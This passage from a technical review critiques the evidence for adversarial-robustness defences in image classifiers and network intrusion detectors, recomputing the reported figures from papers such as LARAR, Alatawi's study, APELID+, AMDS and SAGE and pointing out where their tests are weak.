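| White-box, adapted to the defence | 0.01% | 15.42% | 0.11% |

MAPE loses 1.5 points of clean accuracy, compared with 18 for adversarial training, and does better against every transfer attack in the table. It still leads by 22 points when the attacker trains a copy of the whole system. But its protection almost vanishes once the attacker has the actual weights, because the attacker can follow the gradient through both networks as if they were one. Liu and colleagues call this a common problem of black-box defences. Two earlier perturbation removers in their comparison fell to 0.05% and 0.06%.

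The better choice between the two methods depends largely on how often white-box attacks occur. If every attacked image came from either the ShuffleNet attacker or a white-box attacker, MAPE would classify more of them correctly than the other method until white-box attacks reached about 46% of the total. Its higher clean accuracy also favours it. However, a single leak of the weights could take a defender from facing no white-box attacks to facing only white-box attacks.

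Some of the transfer tests may also have been too easy. The adversarially trained model scored 61.86% on images attacked through an ordinary ResNet-34, higher than its 58.39% on clean images. MAPE also scored slightly higher under one attack than on clean images. An attacker computes the perturbation from the correct label, so a model trained on many such perturbations may learn to predict the label from them. That would help against familiar kinds of attack but not necessarily against new ones. Liu and colleagues aimed to defend against transfer attacks and did not test query attacks, which would target the combined system directly, without a surrogate.

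### Recognising a search in progress

Like the query-history defence of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, *Blacklight* (2020) looks for the near-duplicates that query attacks send. It stores a compact fingerprint of each query and compares it with earlier ones. The paper reports that it often detects attacks within a handful of queries, when they would need several thousand to succeed. The defence doesn't change the model's labels, and it also works against label-only attacks, because they send near-duplicates too.

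Attackers can respond by making fewer or less similar queries. *Blacklight* reports good results against several such countermeasures, including attacks that make visible changes to the input. It also tests a hypothetical attacker who learns the exact gradient from each query. The defence detected all of these attacks when the attacker imitated Carlini-Wagner, a white-box method that searches for a very small change, and 81% when the attacker imitated PGD.

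The paper describes this attacker as effectively approximating a white-box one, but it still queries the service at every step, whereas a white-box attacker searches offline. The 100% and 81% figures therefore apply to very efficient query attacks, not to attackers who know the model.

Query detection can make other defences harder to beat. To average away random noise, an attacker has to send the same input many times, which is the easiest pattern to detect. Fu and colleagues note that detection limits how many queries an attacker can make, so the attacker has to use each one efficiently. An attacker with a good surrogate model could do most of the search offline and finish it with a few queries.

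Matching near-duplicates may work less well on network traffic than on images. Few people submit hundreds of almost identical photographs for innocent reasons, but a backup program or a device that checks a server every minute produces almost identical flows all day. A detector that treated every run of similar flows as an attack would raise many false alarms, while one that ignored familiar runs would miss an attacker whose altered malicious flows resembled the routine ones.

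## What has adversarial training achieved in intrusion detection?

Adversarial training usually makes an intrusion detector more accurate under the attacks used to test it, whether white-box or black-box. None of the studies below found a large gain against white-box attacks but little or no gain against black-box ones. However, the evidence is thin because several studies tested only one kind of attack, or reused the attack methods from training without attacking the finished detector again. The clearest comparison of the two kinds comes from a network that still mislabels about two-thirds of flows under white-box attack.

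### ADV-NN and its successor

Heydari and Nyarko (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection: A Novel Adversarially Trained Neural Network Approach*, trained a small neural network called ADV-NN on UNSW-NB15. They increased the perturbation limit gradually during training and added two penalties to the usual loss. One penalty grows with the difference between the loss gradients at the original and altered flows, and the other with the difference between the network's internal outputs for those flows.

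ADV-NN was 86.04% accurate on clean flows. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, its accuracy stayed above 80% under FGSM and PGD and above 85% under a transfer attack that ran FGSM on a surrogate neural network. The transfer attack is a mild test because it takes only one gradient step on one surrogate. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, which leaves a better defence almost nothing to recover.

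Nasir and colleagues built on this design in a 2026 preprint. Their method, LARAR, measures how much an attack disturbs each hidden layer. If $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the list of numbers that layer $l$ outputs for flow $x$, the layer vulnerability score is

$$\text{LVS}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{\|h^{(l)}(x_i^{\text{adv}}) - h^{(l)}(x_i)\|_2}{\|h^{(l)}(x_i)\|_2}$$

averaged over a batch of $B$ flows. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a layer outputs $(3, 4)$ for a flow and $(3.6, 4.8)$ for its altered copy. The output has length 5 and the change has length 1, so the score is 0.2.

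LARAR adds the term $0.3\sum_l w^{(l)}\,\text{LVS}^{(l)}$ to the training loss. The weights $w^{(l)}$ start at 1, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the network. Nasir and colleagues intended the more vulnerable layers to receive larger weights and therefore stronger penalties.

The formula does the opposite. Training lowers the loss, and because the vulnerability score is never negative, the easiest way to lower this term is to keep reducing the weights. By the end of training, they had fallen to −19.286 and −19.122. When a weight is negative, the loss falls as the layer becomes more vulnerable, so the term rewards vulnerability instead of penalising it.

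The final weights are also weak evidence of which layer is weaker. Adam, the training algorithm, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update if its gradient keeps the same sign. The learning rate was 0.001, and 20 passes through 65,865 flows in batches of 64 make about 20,600 updates. Both weights should therefore fall by about 20.6, to around −19.6, almost regardless of the scores. They would have turned negative near the end of the first pass.

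The vulnerability scores fell during training, by 20% in the first layer and 33.5% in the second, but probably because of other parts of the loss. One of these, a penalty taken from ADV-NN for differing internal outputs, acts directly on the second layer, where the score fell further.

### What LARAR gained

Nasir and colleagues compared LARAR with their own version of ADV-NN and with an undefended network with twice as many units in each layer. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

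| Attack | Undefended | ADV-NN | LARAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.23% | 94.88% | 95.01% |
| FGSM (white-box) | 12.47% | 27.00% | 31.45% |
| PGD (white-box) | 8.92% | 28.70% | 33.18% |
| Transfer (black-box) | 15.34% | 38.29% | 42.51% |

LARAR improves on ADV-NN by about the same amount under white-box and transfer attacks. Its accuracy is higher by 4.45 percentage points under FGSM, 4.48 under PGD and 4.22 under transfer. It removes 6.1% of ADV-NN's errors under FGSM, 6.3% under PGD and 6.8% under transfer, so by this measure the gain is slightly larger under transfer. The reported improvements, about 16% under the white-box attacks and 11% under transfer, are further apart because they are percentages of ADV-NN's accuracy, which was higher under transfer.

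LARAR's accuracy gain over the undefended network was largest under the black-box transfer attack, at 27 points, compared with 24 under PGD and 19 under FGSM.

The white-box test was flawed for both trained networks because its PGD attack was too short. PGD took ten steps of 0.01 from a random point in the box, so it could move each feature at most 0.1 from that point. If a feature's gradient kept the same sign throughout, PGD would on average leave that feature only about 0.09 from its original value in the harmful direction, while FGSM would move it the full 0.3. This probably explains why PGD did less damage than FGSM to ADV-NN and LARAR, although gradient masking could also have contributed. LARAR also trained on this short attack, which may partly explain why it remained so easy to fool.

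All of LARAR's accuracies under attack are below the 50% that guessing would achieve in a two-class problem with equal classes. Precision and recall both fell to about 0.31 under FGSM, so the attack must also have turned many benign flows into false alarms, which an intruder trying to evade detection has no reason to do. Recall is the more relevant figure, and LARAR caught just under a third of malicious flows under either white-box attack.

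It is also unclear whether LARAR improves on the original ADV-NN. Heydari and Nyarko's network kept over 80% accuracy at a limit of 0.15, while the version Nasir and colleagues tested kept 27% to 38% at 0.3. The larger limit may explain much of the difference. But Nasir and colleagues' version was almost nine points more accurate on clean flows, which suggests they trained it differently. Neither paper tests both networks at the same limit.

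Nasir and colleagues attacked each network using its own gradients, which makes their white-box test more informative than one with stored examples. But they give no spread across training runs, so a gain of four points could partly reflect a lucky run. They also propose flagging an attack at run time when a flow's vulnerability score exceeds a threshold. The score compares an altered flow with its original, but an operator sees only the flow that arrives. The preprint doesn't explain how to compute the score from one flow and reports no detection rates.

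### A third class for altered flows

Alatawi (2026) tested transfer attacks on a much larger scale in the preprint *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*. The data were 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, a collection that merges several intrusion datasets. Alatawi used eight attack methods to alter malicious flows so that a surrogate neural network would misclassify them, then tested the altered flows on 15 detectors, including the surrogate.

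The defended detectors learned a third label, adversarial, in addition to normal and attack. An altered flow counted as a successful evasion only if the detector labelled it normal. Across the models, adversarial training cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 0.56 to 0.25.

Alatawi reports this as a reduction of 44.46%, but a fall from 0.56 to 0.25 is a reduction of about 55%. The published figure is very close to 0.25 divided by 0.56, so it seems to be the share of successful attacks that remained rather than the share that the defence prevented.

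The abstract also gives a different starting point, an average ASR of 0.41, but the paper's other results support 0.56. The undefended models caught 87% of unaltered malicious flows on average, and 67% of a mixture of 230,879 unaltered and 205,224 altered ones. They must therefore have missed about 56% of the altered flows.

Results vary widely between attacks, which the average does not show. The table compares ordinary ensembles, which combine several undefended models, with the adversarially trained models and an adversarially trained ensemble. ZOO is a query attack that estimates the gradient from the model's scores, and CW∞ is a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that minimises the largest change to any feature.

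| Attack | ASR, ordinary ensembles | ASR, adversarially trained models | ASR, adversarially trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 |
| FGSM | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 |
| CW∞ | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0 |
| ZOO | not stated | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated evasion by PGD and FGSM, but CW∞ succeeded four times as often against the adversarially trained models as against the ordinary ensembles. A defender who tested only with PGD and FGSM would have missed this.

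The third class may partly explain the near-perfect results. A second classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which of the eight methods had altered a flow, so the methods leave recognisable marks. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021), a systematic review, points out that FGSM puts non-binary values into features that can only be 0 or 1. A detector can learn to spot such impossible values without becoming better at recognising malicious traffic, and an attacker who sent real packets would not produce these values.

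Such marks can't explain everything. ZOO evaded the first stage most often, even though the second classifier also recognised it almost perfectly. The second classifier only has to distinguish ZOO's flows from those of other attacks, while the first has to distinguish them from normal traffic.

The training and test flows came from the same eight methods and the same surrogate, and Alatawi did not run new attacks against the defended detectors. The 2021 review concludes that adversarial training works poorly against attacks unlike those in the training data, and this experiment can't show whether adding the third class avoids that problem. An attacker could train a surrogate on the same three classes and search for flows that the surrogate labels normal rather than adversarial. Alatawi therefore limits the conclusions to the transfer setting and the attacks tested.

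### How much of the gain comes from the model?

In Alatawi's experiment, the choice of model mattered about as much as the training. Calculated from recall in the same way, the ASR was about 0.82 for the undefended surrogate network, 0.7 for a random forest and 0.25 for LightGBM, which adds the outputs of many small decision trees. Undefended LightGBM thus did as well as the average adversarially trained model.

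The adversarially trained ensemble reached an average attack success rate of 0.03, which Alatawi compares with the 0.56 average for all undefended models. A fairer baseline is about 0.25, because the ensemble consists of LightGBM models. Measured against that baseline, the defence still prevents most evasions, at least for these stored attacks.

elShehaby and Matrawy go further and argue that the right architecture can make adversarial training unnecessary. They varied depth, the number of features, the activation function and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They report that a shallow network with fewer features beat adversarially trained deep networks on robustness, clean performance and training cost. Part of that advantage could come from the gradient masking they observed.

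*Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)* reports that an adversarially trained transformer, a type of neural network, consistently beat tuned tree ensembles on the UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT datasets. The attacks could use only possible feature values. The study also reports that the defence reduced the attacks' success and transferability, but its abstract doesn't give separate white-box and black-box figures.

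### An ensemble with one vulnerable member

Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection*, seem to report the largest improvement. They defended APELID, a detector that takes a weighted average of the class probabilities from four tree-based models and a neural network. The neural network has a weight of 0.1, and the tree-based models share the other 0.9.

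The defended version, APELID+, retrains the tree-based models on flows altered by ZOO and HopSkipJump. For the neural network, it uses feature squeezing, which rounds each input to one of 32 levels so that small changes often disappear. The table gives accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset with benign traffic and 11 types of attack.

| What the researchers attacked | Attack | Undefended | Defended |
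|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | FGSM (white-box) | 1.14% | 97.69% |
| Neural network alone | PGD (white-box) | 43.47% | 82.24% |
| Gradient boosting model alone | HopSkipJump (black-box) | 1.19% | 98.76% |
| Whole ensemble | FGSM or PGD (white-box) | 99.70% | 99.96% |
| Whole ensemble | ZOO (black-box) | 99.62% | 99.96% |
| Whole ensemble | HopSkipJump (black-box) | 52.75% | 99.92% |

FGSM reduced the accuracy of APELID's neural network to 1.14%, but the whole ensemble kept its clean accuracy of 99.70%. The neural network has a weight of only 0.1, so it can change the verdict only when the other models are nearly tied. The abstract incorrectly describes the result as a drop in APELID's accuracy from 99.7% to 1.14%.

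The ensemble's accuracy rose by 47 points under HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, and by a quarter of a point under FGSM, a white-box attack. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the two tests attacked different parts of the system. Nguyen and colleagues ran the white-box attacks only on the neural network. An attacker with full access to APELID would attack the tree-based models too, for instance by running HopSkipJump on a private copy. The figure of 99.70% is therefore very little evidence of the ensemble's white-box robustness.

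The combined figures may not describe a possible attack. In the paper's pseudocode, each of the five models receives its own altered copy of a flow, and the ensemble averages their predictions. In a real attack, all five models would receive the same flow. The ensemble's results under FGSM also match its clean results on every measure, which suggests that the tree-based models received unaltered flows during that attack.

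The defended models also need stronger testing. Nguyen and colleagues trained the tree-based models on ZOO and HopSkipJump and tested them with the same two methods. Their pseudocode shows no new attack after retraining, and they give no perturbation limit. Feature squeezing also masks gradients because it rounds its inputs, as the flat detector did, and they don't report an attack designed to get around this masking. They acknowledge that the neural network was not itself adversarially trained, which limits its resistance to gradient attacks.

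The APELID+ paper appeared in the *Journal of Computer Science and Cybernetics*, whereas LARAR and Alatawi's study are preprints. Publication status is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence here, because the LARAR preprint reports attacks that used the defended network's own gradients, while the journal paper reports no comparable test of APELID+.

### When only one kind of attack is tested

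Most early studies addressed white-box attacks, including 60% of those in the 2021 review. *A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks* (Roshan, 2026), a July preprint, defends against them by combining adversarial training with Gaussian data augmentation, which adds random noise to training flows. The adversarial training is meant to protect against particular directions of attack, and the noise against many others.

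Roshan reports that accuracy rose from 26.49% to 96.57% under FGSM and from 49.61% to 89.20% under Carlini-Wagner. These gains of about 70 and 40 points are much larger than LARAR's, but the abstract gives noise settings of only 0.0001 to 0.0009 for the tests of the defence. LARAR's perturbation limit was over 300 times the top of that range. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two studies may scale their features differently, but robustness to such small changes would not imply robustness to larger ones. The abstract reports no black-box result and doesn't specify whether the attacks targeted the defended model or reused examples made for the undefended one.

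Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi's preprint, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, uses an entirely black-box threat model, although it claims to reveal significant differences between white-box and "operational black-box" vulnerability. The attacker knows nothing about the target's architecture, gradients or training data, and trains a surrogate on similar traffic. None of the four detectors in the study has a defence, so it can't show how adversarial training affects either kind of robustness.

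On the CICIDS2017 dataset, the effect of the attacks depended heavily on the target model. A random forest stayed stable under every attack, while a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, lost much of its performance to PGD examples transferred from a surrogate model that was also a multilayer perceptron. The forest may be more robust, or the surrogate may have been a poor approximation of it.

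The other studies give reason to suspect that attacks built on the surrogate were a weak test of the forest. When Nguyen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump directly on APELID's undefended tree-based models, the accuracy of each fell below 14%. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi also list HopSkipJump among their attacks, but they describe all their altered flows as coming from the surrogate's gradients. If so, they never ran an attack that searched for the forest's own weak points.

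### White-box and black-box changes compared

The table compares these results with the three meanings of "trade-off": black-box robustness falls as white-box robustness rises, both rise but by different amounts, or the white-box and black-box tests allow different changes. Figures are accuracies unless marked as attack success rates (ASR). For LARAR, the white-box figure comes from whichever of FGSM and PGD was more effective against each network.

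| Defence and comparison | White-box change | Black-box change | Which meaning fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-NN, original test | No undefended figure in the abstract; over 80% defended | No undefended figure in the abstract; over 85% defended | Unclear without the size of each gain |
| LARAR against the undefended network | 8.92% → 31.45% | 15.34% → 42.51% | Both rise, black-box by more |
| LARAR against its version of ADV-NN | 27.00% → 31.45% | 38.29% → 42.51% | Both rise, by almost the same amount |
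| Alatawi's adversarially trained models | Not tested | ASR 0.56 → 0.25 | None, because the white-box result is missing |
| Alatawi's adversarially trained ensemble against LightGBM | Not tested | ASR about 0.25 → 0.03 | None, because the white-box result is missing |
| APELID+ against APELID | 99.70% → 99.96% | 52.75% → 99.92% (HopSkipJump) | The tests allow different changes |
| Roshan's hybrid defence | 26.49% → 96.57% (FGSM); 49.61% → 89.20% (Carlini-Wagner) | Not reported | None, because the black-box result is missing |

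Black-box robustness doesn't fall in any row, but only the LARAR rows give usable before-and-after figures for both kinds of attack, and stronger tests could change those figures. With steps of 0.06 instead of 0.01, PGD could have crossed the whole permitted box in its ten steps, and LARAR's white-box accuracy might have dropped well below 31.45%. Its transfer accuracy of 42.51% is just as uncertain, because Nasir and colleagues don't describe their surrogate model. Examples crafted on an adversarially trained surrogate might have fooled LARAR more often, as they did the defended image classifiers.

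## Do defences that adapt to the attack do better in intrusion detection?

The evidence so far doesn't show that adaptive defences do better. AMDS, which has the most detailed tests, does much better than adversarial training against one kind of random noise, but slightly worse than an undefended ensemble against every optimised attack. SAGE picks a defence for each flow and does well against attacks it has trained on, but fails against some it hasn't. Adaptive Feature Poisoning raises accuracy under black-box attack while letting more malicious flows through. None of the papers reports a strong attack computed against the defence itself.

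### How AMDS scores a flow

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, combine six classifiers: a decision tree, a random forest, two boosted-tree models (XGBoost and LightGBM), a logistic regression and a small neural network. All six classify each flow, and the system derives three signals:

- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the models' combined prediction is.
- **Disagreement** measures how much the class probabilities vary from model to model.
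- **Anomaly** measures how far the flow lies from the average benign flow, allowing for the way features normally vary together.

After rescaling each signal to lie between 0 and 1, AMDS adds them up into a suspicion score:

$$S = \alpha \hat{H} + \beta \hat{D} + \gamma \hat{A}, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1$$

AMDS chooses its weights according to the type of attack it assumes. If the anomaly signal exceeds 0.5, it assumes a "distribution shift" attack, which here means noise or a constant offset added to the features, and uses the weights (0.443, 0.187, 0.370). Otherwise it assumes a gradient-based attack and uses (0.294, 0.452, 0.253).

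Suppose a flow has an entropy of 0.6, a disagreement of 0.7 and an anomaly of 0.2. The anomaly is below 0.5, so the score is

$$0.294 \times 0.6 + 0.452 \times 0.7 + 0.253 \times 0.2 = 0.54$$

General-purpose weights, fitted to all the attacks together, would have given a score of 0.43, because they put half the total weight on anomaly. AMDS flags the flow if the score exceeds a threshold. Olukola and Rahimi set this threshold so that AMDS flags 10% of unaltered validation flows.

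AMDS then reweights the classifiers for flagged flows. Each classifier's weight is proportional to the cube of its accuracy on the suspected category of attack, so one with 90% accuracy counts 3.4 times as much as one with 60%. If the anomaly signal is within 0.09 of the 0.5 cut-off, AMDS averages these weights with equal ones because the guess is less certain.

AMDS accepts the ensemble's prediction without computing a suspicion score if confidence exceeds 0.85 and disagreement is below 0.15, which was true of 76.5% of test flows. But with six models and seven traffic classes, the disagreement formula can't give more than about 0.14, even if each model assigns a probability of 1 to a different class. Unless the cut-off refers to the rescaled signal, only confidence determines which flows skip the score. An attacker could then avoid the suspicion score by finding a malicious flow that the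 ensemble confidently classifies as benign.

### Where AMDS gains and loses

Olukola and Rahimi compared AMDS with the same six models with equally weighted votes and with an ensemble adversarially trained on PGD examples. The table gives accuracy on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The perturbation limit for FGSM and both versions of PGD was 0.02, or 2% of a feature's standard deviation.

| Test | Standard ensemble | Adversarially trained ensemble | AMDS |
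|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered flows | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| FGSM | 95.9% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ limit | 95.9% | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ limit | 82.6% | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.6% | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| SPSA | 95.7% | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| Injection | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| Morphing | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |

SPSA estimates the gradient by changing all the features at random and comparing the model's outputs. It needs only queries to the model, so it is a black-box attack, although Olukola and Rahimi list it among the gradient-based attacks.

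Compared with the standard ensemble, adversarial training raised accuracy by 0.6 points under PGD with the $\ell_\infty$ limit and lowered it by 4.3 points under SPSA. The SPSA result is the only one in intrusion detection described so far in which adversarial training made a detector less accurate under a black-box attack. That loss is probably real, but the PGD gain amounts to only three of the 500 flows used per attack and may be chance. AMDS was 2.3 points less accurate than the adversarially trained ensemble under PGD and 3.6 points more accurate under SPSA, but it doesn't reverse the trade-off because it was less accurate than the standard ensemble under both attacks.

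AMDS averages 84.8% accuracy across the seven attacks, compared with 80.9% for the standard ensemble and 80.3% for the adversarially trained one. That lead comes from the injection attack. Across the other six attacks, AMDS averages 85.0%, the standard ensemble 85.3% and the adversarially trained ensemble 84.8%.

Injection adds random noise with a spread of 5% of each feature's standard deviation, and morphing raises every feature by 5% of its standard deviation. Neither is optimised to make a malicious flow look benign, and the results include impossible values such as fractional packet counts. The changes are also larger than the limit used in the PGD tests.

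The comparison also favours AMDS because it learned its weights from examples of injection and morphing, while the adversarially trained ensemble learned only from PGD examples. An ensemble trained on noisy flows might have done as well as AMDS without predicting the attack category.

AMDS also appears to raise more false alarms than the other two ensembles. On unaltered flows, its accuracy is 96.3%, but its F1 score averaged over the traffic classes is only 32.7%. Both figures are consistent with a test set containing only benign flows, with AMDS's errors spread over two other classes. The other two ensembles' scores also fit this explanation. If the test set does contain only benign flows, the false-positive rate is 3.7% for AMDS, 1.7% for the standard ensemble and 0.7% for the adversarially trained one.

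### Which model supplied the gradients?

The AMDS paper doesn't name the model that Olukola and Rahimi used to compute the gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD. Only the ensemble's logistic regression and neural network have usable gradients, so whichever model they used, both attacks were transfer attacks on the four tree-based classifiers that make up most of the ensemble.

The success rates suggest the same. Olukola and Rahimi aimed to keep only attacks that succeeded more than half the time, yet the standard ensemble stayed about 96% accurate against FGSM and PGD with the $\ell_\infty$ limit. If these attacks met that target, Olukola and Rahimi must have measured success on a different model. They call PGD with the $\ell_2$ limit weak because it succeeded only 16.6% of the time, but that figure is the ensemble's error rate, and no other optimised attack in the table produced a higher one.

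The standard ensemble kept 95.9% accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.02, but only 82.6% under PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.02. Every perturbation within the $\ell_2$ limit is also within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, so the $\ell_\infty$ attack should have done at least as much damage. Unless the two attacks used different flows or settings, the $\ell_\infty$ attack must have missed many adversarial flows within its limit. The figures of 95.9%, 96.5% and 94.2% are therefore weak evidence of white-box robustness.

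### Does the suspicion score detect attacks?

Olukola and Rahimi report an average AUC of 0.942 for the suspicion score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked flow scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But AMDS flagged only 2.4% of FGSM flows, 1.8% of $\ell_\infty$ PGD flows and 14.0% of $\ell_2$ PGD flows.

These figures can't all describe the same detector at the stated threshold. If it flags 10% of unaltered flows but only 2.4% of FGSM flows, the other 97.6% of FGSM flows score lower than every flagged unaltered flow. The AUC can then be at most $1 - 0.976 \times 0.10$, or about 0.90, but the reported AUC for FGSM is 0.943.

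The fast route may explain the mismatch. Olukola and Rahimi may have calculated the AUC from the scores of all flows but measured detection after the ensemble had accepted the flows it was confident about. In that case, the score could separate attacked flows from unaltered ones fairly well, but AMDS would rarely use it on the attacks that matter, and an operator would get the 2% detection rate.

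The adaptive tests were also weak. One attack started from benign flows and searched in random directions, although an evader needs to start from a malicious flow. The other started from FGSM examples and followed an approximate gradient. Both aimed to lower the suspicion score while causing an error, but neither lowered the score.

| Attack | Standard ensemble | AMDS |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.1% | 94.6% |
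| PGD, $\ell_2$ limit | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Adaptive, random search | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Adaptive, starting from FGSM | 95.8% | 94.4% |

Olukola and Rahimi suggest that an attacker may find it hard to lower all three signals and still cause an error. A simpler explanation is that the search barely worked, since the stronger adaptive attack did about as much damage as the FGSM examples it started from. An attacker with full knowledge could instead run PGD with the $\ell_2$ limit, so AMDS's accuracy under the best white-box attack is at most about 80%, not 94.4%.

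The paper's attack success rate of 4.2% under the stronger adaptive attack appears to belong to the standard ensemble, which misclassified 4.2% of flows, compared with 5.6% for AMDS. Olukola and Rahimi caution that two attacks can't establish robustness and that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

AMDS's advantage disappeared on UNSW-NB15, where average accuracy under attack was 52.9% for the standard ensemble and 52.7% for AMDS. Olukola and Rahimi attribute this to the larger number of features, 190 instead of 77. With the same limit on each feature, the overall perturbation can be about 1.57 times as large, so they think the attacks overwhelmed the underlying models. When they halved the limit, AMDS gained half a point over the standard ensemble. But the standard ensemble's accuracy fell to 51.5%, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation because the attacks should have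 been weaker.

### Picking a defence for each flow

Another approach is to train several defences and use a separate classifier to choose between them. *SAGE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) uses ten defences, including PGD adversarial training, TRADES, defensive distillation and feature squeezing. The researchers recorded which defence worked best on each attacked flow, then trained the classifier to predict that defence from the flow's features. Running the classifier takes about a millisecond per flow, compared with 23 to 27 milliseconds for trying every defence.

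Chen and colleagues claim that SAGE greatly improves white-box robustness and stays competitive against black-box attacks. The table compares SAGE with the best single defence on four datasets, three of them from industrial or other connected devices. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the traffic classes.

| Dataset | Unaltered flows: single → SAGE | PGD: single → SAGE | ZOO: single → SAGE |
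|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 88.65 → 94.79 | 74.06 → 84.15 | 88.64 → 95.34 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 94.81 → 98.84 | 67.17 → 60.85 | 94.81 → 97.50 |
| X-IIoTID | 93.11 → 98.17 | 77.77 → 80.48 | 93.11 → 98.14 |
| Edge-IIoTset | 94.45 → 97.80 | 94.18 → 94.80 | 94.56 → 98.59 |

SAGE's gain over the single defence is larger under ZOO, the black-box attack, than under PGD on three of the four datasets. On WUSTL-IIoT, SAGE does worse than the single defence under PGD. The single defence scores almost the same under ZOO as on unaltered flows, so SAGE's gain under ZOO comes mostly from classifying ordinary traffic better.

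The claimed pattern does appear when SAGE is compared with the undefended network. On UNSW-NB15, SAGE raises the score from 30.78 to 84.15 under PGD and from 83.51 to 95.34 under ZOO. But the undefended network already scored well under ZOO, which left much less room for improvement.

These results also can't establish white-box robustness. Chen and colleagues perturbed the test flows once for each attack and perturbation limit, then tested every defence on the same perturbed flows. A fixed set of examples can be a white-box test of at most one network, so for nearly all the defences, the PGD column measures performance against transfer attacks. An attacker who knew the whole system could attack each defence in turn and keep any flow that makes the selector choose that defence and also fools it.

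The selector may also have had an unfair advantage because it was trained and tested on the same flows. The flows were attacked with a limit of 0.1 in training and limits of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3 in testing. The selector could partly have learned which defence suited each flow, rather than how to recognise an attack.

SAGE often failed against attacks that Chen and colleagues left out of the selector's training. On WUSTL-IIoT, its score under DeepFool fell from 36.24 to 0.99, which is no better than the undefended network's 1.41. On Edge-IIoTset, its score under CaFA, an attack designed to keep feature values feasible, fell from 70.51 to 31.13. Leaving out three attacks lowered the average over all attacks by only one to six points, because most of the test attacks were still in the training data. Chen and colleagues take the small drop in the average as evidence of stability, but a real attacker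 can use an attack the selector has never seen.

An earlier version of the system, *DYNAMITE* (Chen, Gungor and colleagues, 2025), also shows no consistent difference between white-box and black-box gains. It chooses among nine defences. On UNSW-NB15, it improved on the best single defence by 12.4 points under PGD, a white-box attack, and by 3.2 points under ZOO, a black-box attack. On WUSTL-IIoT, the gains were 5.7 points under PGD and 7.6 under ZOO.

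### Adding noise when someone is probing

Adaptive Feature Poisoning tries to stop a black-box attacker from learning how the detector behaves. The name is misleading, because here it is the defender who alters the features, just before the classifier reads them. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, describe the process:

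1. Record normal values of traffic features, such as duration and bytes per second, along with the system's response time and processor use.
2. Watch the response time and processor use for a sudden change, which may mean that someone is probing the system.
3. After such a change, compare recent traffic with the normal profile and find the features that have shifted most.
4. Add random noise to the features, with more noise on those that have shifted.

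The noise added to feature $i$ is equally likely to take any value between $-\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_i$, where

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\delta_i$$

and $\delta_i$ measures how far the feature has moved from its normal profile. With invented settings of $\epsilon_{\text{base}} = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, a feature with a deviation of 5 gets noise of up to 0.11, eleven times the base level.

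The method resembles the score-altering defences for images, except that its noise can change the predicted label. It is also unclear how the noise would mislead an attacker who measures response times, since a random forest takes about as long to classify a slightly altered flow as the original.

Ennaji and colleagues tested the defence on a random forest with three black-box attacks. Without an attack or a defence, the forest was 99.25% accurate and detected 97% of malicious flows.

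| Attack | Accuracy: before → after defence | Malicious flows caught: before → after defence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent probing, which infers the detector's behaviour from side effects | 85.2% → 89.1% | 18% → 3% |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 25.5% → 61.5% | 95% → 42% |
| Decision boundary search | 17% → 90% | 10% → 1% |

The forest's accuracy rose under all three attacks, but it caught fewer malicious flows each time. Under silent probing, the defended forest's accuracy was 89.1%, which a detector could match by labelling every flow benign, because 89.1% of the test flows are benign. The boundary attack used only 100 flows, and the 90% accuracy under that attack probably has the same explanation.

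Without the defence, the transfer attack hardly helped the attacker. The forest still caught 95% of malicious flows, though it raised false alarms on 83% of benign ones. With the defence, it raised fewer false alarms but missed 58% of malicious flows instead of 5%. Ennaji and colleagues report the accuracy after the defence as 89.1% in their discussion but 61.5% in their results table.

They also report 99.3% accuracy when the defence runs only after it detects a change. In that test it altered 100 of 1,314,720 flows, which could change the accuracy by at most 0.008 percentage points. The result shows that the defence rarely alters traffic, but it does not show whether the defence stops attacks.

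Ennaji and colleagues ran no white-box attacks, but an attacker with a copy of the forest could easily evade the defence. They could search for an evasive flow offline, without changing the live system's response time, and choose one that the forest still classifies as benign after the noise shifts it slightly. They might also trigger the defence on purpose with harmless traffic before sending the malicious flows, since the forest caught fewer malicious flows when the defence was active.

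### Screening, smoothing and voting

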